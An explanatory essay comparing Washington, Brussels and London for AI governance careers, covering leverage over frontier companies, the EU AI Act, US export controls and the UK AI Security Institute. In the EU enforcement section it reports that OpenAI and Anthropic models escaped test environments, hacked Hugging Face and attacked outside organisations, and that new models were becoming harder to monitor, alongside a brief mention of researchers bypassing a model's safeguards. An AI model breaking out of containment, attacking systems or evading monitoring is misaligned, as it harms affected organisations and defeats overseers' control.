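# Choosing between Washington, Brussels and London for a career in AI governance

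## The question and how people have answered it

AI governance is the work of shaping how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. Laws and regulations are its most visible part. *Working in US AI policy* (2019), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good through their careers, also includes shared norms, best practice and private contracts. Much of the field concerns frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. People who enter the field to reduce the risks of advanced AI usually weigh three cities. Washington is home to the US government, which has jurisdiction over most of those companies. Brussels houses the institutions behind the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. London has Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, the UK government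 body that tests advanced models.

In AI governance, government staff draft laws, write rules, run tests and advise ministers or legislators. Think tanks study policy problems and make proposals to officials, while advocacy groups build coalitions and press for particular measures. Policy teams at AI companies deal with governments and help set their company's own rules. Only governments hold what 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* calls formal powers, such as the US Commerce Department's authority to control exports of advanced chips. Everyone else relies on research, argument and the trust of people in office, and this informal power can matter as much as formal power.

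A choice of city is harder to reverse in a policy career than in technical research, because a machine learning result is worth the same in Berkeley as in Cambridge. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020), an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that governance researchers' connections and credentials also carry over fairly well from one country to another. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and most of the debate over the three cities took place on its Forum. Policy experience carries over much less. The post's example was a strong network in Berlin, which helps a person find the next job in Berlin far more than one in Washington. Similarly, knowing how a bill gets through Congress is little use in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. Citizenship is also a legal barrier, since most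 US federal roles require it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*.

### Four factors

A person comparing the cities is comparing products of four factors:

*expected impact = chance of getting an influential role × the government's leverage over frontier AI × share of its decisions the role can shift × how much better the person would do than the next candidate*

The chance of getting an influential role depends on hiring rules and on the applicant, including their personal fit and career capital. Personal fit means how well someone would do in a role compared with others who could fill it, taking into account language, nationality and temperament. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that help a person have a bigger impact later.

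Most of the debate has been about leverage, which is how much a government can change what frontier AI companies do through laws, purchasing, export controls or persuasion. A government's leverage is the same for every applicant.

The share of decisions is the part of that leverage that a single post handles. It is small for most posts but can rise sharply in a policy window, a short period in which a decision that was out of reach becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. 80,000 Hours uses both cases to argue that people should build expertise before a window opens, because those who arrive afterwards may be too late. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) saw such a window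 in London in July 2026, just after Andy Burnham became prime minister.

The last factor accounts for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened if the next candidate had taken it. This difference is usually larger for neglected problems, because when few people work on a problem, the next candidate is less likely to care or know much about it.

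To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a French lawyer judges Washington's leverage to be five times that of Brussels, puts her chance of an influential role at 2% in Washington and 20% in Brussels, and expects the other two factors to be equal. Washington scores 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 and Brussels 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so Brussels is twice as good for her. For an American who agrees about leverage but has the opposite chances, Washington scores 1.0 and Brussels 0.02, so he would be right to choose Washington.

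All four factors are judgments. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, and the French lawyer's two-to-one lead would mean very little. The fourth factor is especially hard to observe. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons: the employer might have found nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate might be far better than the runner-up, and the runner-up is now free to do good somewhere else. The third factor is also hard to quantify. 80,000 Hours once divided the discretionary US federal budget among officials and got about $142 million a year for each senior executive or political appointee. It described the figure as more of an upper bound, since the method counts the same dollars several times, and added that much of an official's influence is unrelated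 to budgets.

It is even uncertain whether the work will do good or harm. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* conceded in September 2023 that nobody was sure which governance strategies were best, and the more influence a person has, the more harm they do by backing a bad policy.

### The case for Washington, and the first European replies

In 2019, 80,000 Hours argued for a career in Washington, after conversations with senior US officials, congressional staff, researchers at AI labs and others. Its guide gave four reasons. The US government is powerful and likely to be involved in advanced AI. The chance of reaching an influential post is high enough, given the stakes, to justify trying. Few people in government understood advanced AI, and the government was somewhat keen to hire. A government career also leaves many options open. The organisation called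 the path high-risk and high-reward, with a real chance of achieving little, and thought there was room for hundreds of people.

80,000 Hours addressed this advice to Americans and told other readers in 2019 that some of the best long-term US positions would be closed to them. In the July 2023 revision, it softened this to "much harder for you to get". When a reader of the 2019 announcement asked about the EU, the reply in the comments was that AI policy work there could be very valuable, but that few if any of the top AI companies were based there. The reply added that UK citizens might do better to focus on British policy.

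Europeans soon wrote their own assessments. In *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, Torges (2019) listed the ways European governments could influence AI. They could act directly on DeepMind or on American companies operating in Europe, or indirectly through international bodies and rules that other countries copy. Torges worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose staff came mainly from Europe, so he had reason to hope for a strong case for Europe, but he concluded that the best case for working there "probably rests on personal fit and comparative advantage" and called the more general reasons fairly weak. Of the four factors, he was relying on the applicant's chances rather than Europe's leverage.

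Lauro Langosco, who interviewed people in and around the EU institutions the same year, described a career there as a bet on commercial regulation and trade policy. He leaned, without much confidence, towards starting in a national government, because people move from national posts to EU ones more easily than the other way. He also heard in his interviews that two or three fairly junior officials may draft a given piece of EU legislation, which later writers repeated as a point in favour of Brussels.

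*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* ranked US national security policy above European foreign policy and UK science and technology policy for impact. Its anonymous writer also judged it more impactful than EU regulation, though "more weakly". The main reason was that most leading AI developers were American, and it would be surprising if a foreign government had more influence over them than their own. The writer considered Britain's AI sector the strongest in Europe but expected British rules to have less influence abroad than American or EU ones. However, if hundreds of effective altruists went to Washington and only a handful worked in Europe, the writer thought the next person might do more good in Europe.

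In the same post, the writer said that the EU's policy window for AI was closing fast and that the next major law after the coming one might be ten to twenty years away. The window stayed open longer than that suggests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators did not agree on it until December 2023.

Interest grew during those negotiations. Aird's *Collection of work on ‘Should you focus on the EU’* has fourteen entries from 2019 to early 2023, nine of them from 2022. The fullest is Nicolas's *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022), which lists arguments on both sides without weighing them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The arguments in favour are the EU's influence on rules elsewhere, the legislation it was then working on, a political culture that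 favours caution, and the standing that people would earn by taking part. The arguments against are Europe's weak AI industry, its irrelevance if militaries build the decisive systems, the danger of slowing American developers more than Chinese ones, and the possibility that the EU itself might weaken or break up. Nicolas acknowledged that he was not neutral. He thought the EU relevant on balance, and the post advertised a job in EU policy at his employer, the Future of Life Institute.

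In the comments, one reader pointed out that Nicolas had mixed up the EU's relevance to AI with the value of working there. A career in Brussels can be worthwhile because EU policy matters for animal welfare, for instance, even if the EU has little leverage over AI. Nicolas changed the title. Another commenter, Richard, expected that governing AGI would require quick and decisive action, which he doubted the EU could take. Nicolas agreed for emergencies that governments must handle within three to six months, where a US president can act by executive order. For anything slower he preferred Brussels, because he saw Congress as deadlocked and the EU as able to pass technology laws relatively easily. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast AI advances. MathiasKB's *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (2022) made that dependence its main thesis.

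The participants also disagreed on whether Brussels was short of people. Nicolas called the lack of money and staff there an unfortunate mistake. Aird, in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022), listed further ways EU policy could matter but still thought the EU was "probably getting enough attention".

### Levin's challenge after the AI Act deal

The most direct challenge to the preference for Washington came from Trevor Levin in December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Levin worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and his portfolio included the EU, though he said he was no expert on it. The deal covered general-purpose models and placed extra duties on the most capable ones. France, Germany and Italy had almost succeeded in removing these provisions a month earlier.

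Levin thought the EU had moderate leverage over AI companies. Its market was large enough that they would probably accept sensible rules that did not cost too much, though they might go to court or leave if the rules were clumsy. Regulators could therefore impose some costs on developers, and he thought those costs should come from rules that improve safety. He expected rules on training to have the most effect outside Europe, because a company can release a different chatbot in Europe but is unlikely to train a separate model for that market.

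He wrote that the picture had shifted towards the EU over the past year, and that people should re-examine the conventional wisdom that American leverage makes Washington the better choice even for Europeans. He suggested encouraging Europeans who worry about catastrophic risk to look for useful work in the EU before moving to the US. He had in mind jobs in the bodies that write technical standards, in policy research, and in the offices that would enforce the Act, above all the new AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models. He did not claim that Brussels was now better than Washington.

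One commenter drew the opposite lesson, that there was less left to influence in Brussels because the text of the Act was mostly fixed, while the American approach was still undecided and so offered more opportunities. Levin agreed that the text was mostly fixed but said it left many important details to standards organisations and the member states' implementing bodies. The commenter then asked whether he now expected this process to matter more to the world than he had at first. Levin answered that in spring 2023 he had realised the Act might cover the systems that worried him most. By the summer he thought much of its value would depend on implementation, since the same words could lead to useful safety requirements or only add costs. In November he feared that the relevant provisions would be removed, but they survived in December.

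On the main point, the commenter and Levin were talking about different stages of lawmaking, and Levin was right that the second stage was still open. The Code of Practice, which details how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties, had not yet been written and came out only in July 2025. Levin's own account also shows how quickly a judgment about leverage can change, since his went from hope to near-despair and back within nine months.

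### Brussels and Washington since 2024

*Current paths to impact in EU AI policy*, an anonymous post from February 2024 by someone with long experience in the field, called the AI Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact" and advised people to join at once, because early choices would constrain later ones. In *Europe’s current role in the global governance of AI*, Chiara argued more modestly that a European policy community complements American and British efforts. She had a stake in the answer because she worked at Talos, which trains people for EU AI policy, but she also asked whether Europe was now too small to make others follow its rules on AI.

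80,000 Hours continued to favour Washington. Its November 2025 guide opens with the statement that the US government "may be the single most important actor" in how AI develops, then discusses which American institutions to join, without comparing Washington with Brussels or London. In a later career review, 80,000 Hours describes the federal government as likely to be the world's most consequential AI regulator because it has jurisdiction over the leading companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. It also argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, which is close to Levin's argument about Brussels but applied to Washington.

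At least one research group has spent its own money based on a similar view. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in London and Washington, describes its new Washington office as central to its plans. In its job notice *Head of US Policy*, GovAI writes that its US policy team could grow from six researchers to dozens.

Most recently, in February 2026, a few effective altruists who were current or former European Commission staff urged more people to join the EU institutions. They had an interest in recruiting colleagues, and they timed their post to a hiring competition that they said takes place only about every five years. Their case covered global health, animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI. On AI, they stressed that the AI Office both helps to write the rules for frontier companies and enforces them.

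They wrote that most Commission posts have fairly little impact, and that being in the right unit matters more than seniority, though the right unit is hard to identify from outside. In such a unit, even a junior official can decide what kinds of tests AI companies must run. They also thought that this official's impact is often entirely counterfactual, because anyone else in the post would probably have very different priorities. They used the UK civil service, where they saw an established community of like-minded officials, as their benchmark for neglectedness. They did not claim that Brussels was a better place than Washington to work on AI.

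## What each government can require of frontier AI companies

Most of the companies that train the most capable models are American. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August 2026, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It also listed Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the US, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. It called Google DeepMind a US lab, though its headquarters are in London. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and their parent company, Alphabet, is in California. The EU's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris, whose models trail those of the three leaders.

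Location matters because a government can send inspectors, subpoenas and court orders to a company on its territory. Its power over a foreign company depends on what the company wants from it, usually access to customers.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so federal authority over the companies lies mostly with the president and his agencies, who must use powers Congress granted for other purposes. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks before release. Companies take part in these tests by agreement, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed up, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

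President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered. The order rules out any mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

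The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also saw a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. That is a serious limit for anyone worried mainly about engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, because a model could pose either risk and still fall below a threshold based on hacking ability.

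CSIS doubted that Trump's order would change how companies dealt with the government. On June 12, ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department went much further. Anthropic had just released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few partners working on cyberdefence. The department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied inside the US as well as abroad, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

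The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product in this account, but the government's letter had given it no specific details.

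Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls. Anthropic also publicly promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It had worked with federal testers for almost two years, but these commitments went beyond what the June order had invited companies to do.

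Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In its launch announcement, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration then approved a broad launch, which *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported would take place on July 9.

Commentators on both sides of American politics concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued this on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, and the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, agreed in August. Just Security, a law and policy site, had argued in response to the June order that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute. That may be true, but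 only if somebody sues. Commerce relied on export powers, and Anthropic complied the same day. Congress did grant those powers, although their use against a chatbot that runs on American servers is open to legal doubt.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal journal Lawfare, pointed out that this left unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

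The government is also a large customer. According to the Center for American Progress, a fight with Anthropic began in February, after the company tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems. The administration has been trying in court to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work and agreed to limit GPT-5.6. In the Center's view, it made both decisions having taken note of how the government treated its competitor.

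States have passed their own binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. A million dollars is very little to these companies, but the state laws create a legal duty to comply, which the June order did not.

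Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he issued an executive order telling his advisers to work with Congress on a federal framework that would override these laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law himself, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had passed no general override by early December 2026, and opponents were still contesting the administration's efforts in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). State laws therefore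 continue to apply unless a court blocks them.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought that a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. Oversight is easier to achieve because committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena officials, which might force the administration to disclose its framework. A federal standard needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. The most likely law is therefore a compromise in which companies accept some federal duties and states temporarily lose some of their powers. The Obernolte-Trahan draft already has a sponsor from each party. The prospect of new oversight and legislation makes 2027 a promising year for congressional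 staff who know AI policy, though Congress could fail to agree on anything.

### The European Union

The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its duties for these models began in August 2025. All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or by other means.

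The AI Office could not enforce these duties in the first year, but since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Commission can also order a company to change a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a worldwide annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, though losing the European market would probably cost it more.

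EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 and delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing among job applicants. One of these rules, the duty to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights, now applies from December 2, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The amendments did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so news reports that the EU has postponed the Act can mislead people who care mainly about frontier companies.

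On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

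The Commission soon faced a harder case. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission questioned both companies in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. According to Uuk's summary, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

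The Commission had imposed no fine and ordered no changes by December 6, 2026. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers therefore disputed the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption matters well beyond these two cases because labs use their strongest models internally before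 releasing them, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. If the exemption covers such use, the AI Office can act only once a company puts the model on the market.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. A technical specialist who can tell whether a company's evaluation is sound would be useful for this work.

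### The United Kingdom

The British government relies on persuasion. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with the companies. It has no legal right to access a model and cannot delay a release. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but as of December 2026 the UK does not appear to have such a law. Companies must obey British laws on data protection, online safety and competition, but none of these requires them to have a frontier model tested for catastrophic risks.

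Companies nevertheless give AISI considerable access. Anthropic said the institute and the US government were among those that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. AISI's October 2026 report on a test it ran in July shows that it also had access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

Voluntary testing works best when a company learns of a weakness before launch and wants to fix it for its own sake. It is least useful when a fix would delay an important product and the company disagrees about the danger, because AISI can then only advise the company. AISI can still inform ministers, who might propose a law. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills, which is harder for an American president. That makes the policy window that Cavanaugh and Singer saw in London more valuable.

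Parliament could also make rules for Google DeepMind's staff and offices in London. Alphabet could respond by moving sensitive work to California, though it would risk losing researchers who do not want to move.

### Objections to each city

The oldest objection to Brussels, also on Nicolas's list, is that the EU is not an AI power. One reply is Levin's point about the size of the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered requests from a regulator on another continent, which supports that point, but neither has yet had to give up anything valuable.

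Europe has a critical place in the chip supply chain because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Stopping their sale would eventually slow AI development almost everywhere. The Dutch government decides on export licences for these machines, and the AI Office has no role in those decisions. Washington also has influence over where ASML can sell the machines because they contain American technology. ASML's position is therefore a better reason to work on export policy in The Hague than to regulate models in Brussels.

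A more serious objection from the same list is that governments may build the decisive systems in military or national security programmes. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU would have no authority over a secret American project anyway. The US government clearly wants advanced AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum of June 5, 2026 to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Sobhan quoted CIA Director John Ratcliffe comparing such models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

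For now, though, American agencies mostly buy models from companies that also sell to the public. The AI Act still covers a model sold in Europe, even if an American agency uses it too. The objection would become decisive if the US government took over development or kept the best models for itself. The Anthropic episode was a mild version of the second case, since no European could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". If Washington keeps a model out of Europe, the AI Office has very little left to regulate, so Brussels is a much weaker choice for people who expect this. London would be only somewhat better, since Britain's close intelligence ties with the US might let it learn about a US government programme but would not let it set the terms.

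Washington's weakness is that a president can quickly undo what he or his predecessor did. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The export controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days. An official who spends two years designing a testing programme may see the next administration abolish it. EU law can also change, as the delay to the high-risk rules shows, but it changes more slowly because the Commission has to propose an amendment and both the Parliament and the member states have to agree. The speed of executive action can also help people who want stricter rules. In June 2026 an administration that had rejected AI licensing took two models off the market within hours, whereas the AI Office spent the autumn asking questions.

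London's position is weak because a company can withdraw access to its models whenever it likes. Competition makes this more likely, because a lab racing to release a model has less time for outside testers. The US government could also end the access. The June 12 order applied to all foreign nationals and made no public exception for British officials, and Conner's question about sharing models with other governments has no public answer. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling models in Britain, but companies would lose less by leaving the British market than by leaving the EU's.

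## How one government's rules and tests reach other countries

A European rule on AI does little for people in Brazil or Japan unless companies or governments outside Europe follow it too. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict whether it would extend to AI in a GovAI report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal. If the effect is strong, someone working in Brussels can change what AI companies do worldwide.

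The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules in countries that do not require them, and *de jure* when other governments write rules influenced by the EU's. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had both effects. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and move it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

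### When a company applies EU rules everywhere

A company that faces a new EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it has to decide whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or only in Europe. Building on Bradford's work, Siegmann and Anderljung gave five conditions that favour staying and selling a single product:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
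- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect, since otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the staff to punish violations.
- Customers do not react much to a higher price or a weaker product. Europeans cannot easily buy elsewhere, and people outside Europe will accept the compliant version.
- Keeping separate versions costs more than selling one.

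The third condition is hard to meet even for a law with large fines. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and according to a 2021 count that the report cites, 98% of the major GDPR cases referred there were still unresolved.

The company's choice can be written as a short calculation. Let P be its yearly profit from the EU before compliance costs, c the cost of complying there, d the cost of keeping a separate EU version, and g the extra cost of complying everywhere, including sales lost outside Europe. It earns P − c − d with two versions, P − c − g with one, and nothing from Europe if it leaves. Therefore:

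*leave if P < c + the smaller of d and g; otherwise, comply everywhere if d > g*

The table applies this to three rules, with invented numbers in millions of euros a year.

| Rule | P | c | d | g | Profit with two versions | Profit with one version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | 500 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 494 | 485 | Separate EU version |
| Keep dangerous biology research out of the training data | 500 | 60 | 300 | 40 | 140 | 400 | Comply everywhere |
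| The same training rule with a very expensive approval process | 500 | 480 | 300 | 40 | −280 | −20 | Leave |

The first two rows quantify Levin's point that rules on training spread more readily than rules on chatbots, since d is tiny for a notice and very large for a second training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product into two versions early or late "forking", depending on when in development the split happens. Tesla forked late when it limited its Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

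But many safety measures come after the main training run. A company can fine-tune a finished model or filter its answers, and can do either for European users alone. Siegmann and Anderljung recognised that this would make separate versions much cheaper. Levin's argument therefore applies best to rules that a company cannot meet in these ways.

Some of the AI Act's duties for the most capable models should spread for a different reason: g is close to zero. Once a company has tested a model for the EU, the results hold for the same model in every other country. The company also has to protect every copy from theft, because a thief can take the model from whichever data centre is least secure.

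In June 2026, Anthropic applied one government's rule worldwide when it shut down its newest models in every country after the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals. Siegmann and Anderljung had included the cost of identifying customers in d, but they expected it to be low for EU rules because a company can usually tell where a user is from their internet address. The US order depended on citizenship, which is much harder to check.

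### What the 2022 report predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. They were most confident about a de facto effect for products that companies tend to design once for the whole world, such as medical devices. For general-purpose models, they considered it likely in some cases, depending on whether the final law covered such models and whether compliance meant changing how companies trained them. Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings, forecast a more limited effect.

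The GovAI report described four ways EU rules could have a de jure effect, meaning that other governments adopt similar laws. Governments may copy a law they admire, the EU may promote its rules in international bodies, companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, and the EU may use trade terms as pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that California might borrow from the EU but that the US federal government probably would not. They considered China more likely than the US to copy EU rules. They did not expect many Chinese companies to apply EU rules within China, because the largest ones mostly sold only there or already had separate products for foreign markets.

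Their most confident prediction is still untested, because the delayed high-risk rules will not apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028 (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). For now, the evidence has to come from the rules on general-purpose models.

### What companies have done

Most frontier companies chose to stay in the EU and follow the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign go without the legal certainty that signatories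 get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, but that is the chapter that deals with catastrophic risk. Its partial signature therefore matters more for such risks than it may seem. Meta refused to sign the Code, but in September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball described this commitment as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. No regulator can enforce it, so it is an easier promise to make than the Code. It also leaves the EU's rules stricter than federal ones, so the second condition for a Brussels effect still holds.

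Signing the Code shows that a company intends to comply in Europe. A de facto effect would show up as the company also acting differently elsewhere because of the EU. OpenAI came closest to documenting such a change in July 2026, when it explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). That work covers models OpenAI sells around the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published frameworks for testing and managing catastrophic risks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Code did not create these practices, though it may have made them more thorough and harder to abandon, which would be valuable.

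Companies have also delayed or withheld products, which the simple calculation leaves out. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no launch date. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. A study covered in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) found that privacy rules slow the release of language models there. Neither case concerns the AI Act's rules for frontier models, but both show that companies will delay European releases when compliance is awkward. A delay also weakens the Brussels effect, because customers elsewhere get the product before it has to meet EU rules.

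*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. If regulators accept this reading, companies will find it harder to avoid the Act by leaving the European market, and the Act will reach further into the labs' internal work.

### What other governments have done

Governments have copied the EU's AI rules less than European politicians hoped. Chatham House, a London think tank, judged that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It said many countries that might have followed the EU turned away from binding rules, worked through other regional bodies, or sought closer ties with the US or China. It added that critics see Europe as regulating an industry in which it has little stake. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found the effect less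 apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media.

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) took the opposite view of the facts, counting the AI Act among the laws that foreign governments increasingly feel compelled to follow. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of EU technology rules, called this "regulatory imperialism". South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers some support for ITIF's view of the facts, since it puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the AI Act does for high-risk ones.

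California is the more important case because so many frontier companies have their headquarters there. Its 2025 law resembles the Code's safety chapter in its requirements on catastrophic risks and serious incidents. But in August 2024, California's legislature had already passed a bill requiring written safety plans, which the governor vetoed, and the Code was not published until July 2025. The law and the Code probably both drew on the same research and on what the labs were already doing. The similarity lets companies reuse much of the same paperwork, but it is weak evidence that California copied the EU.

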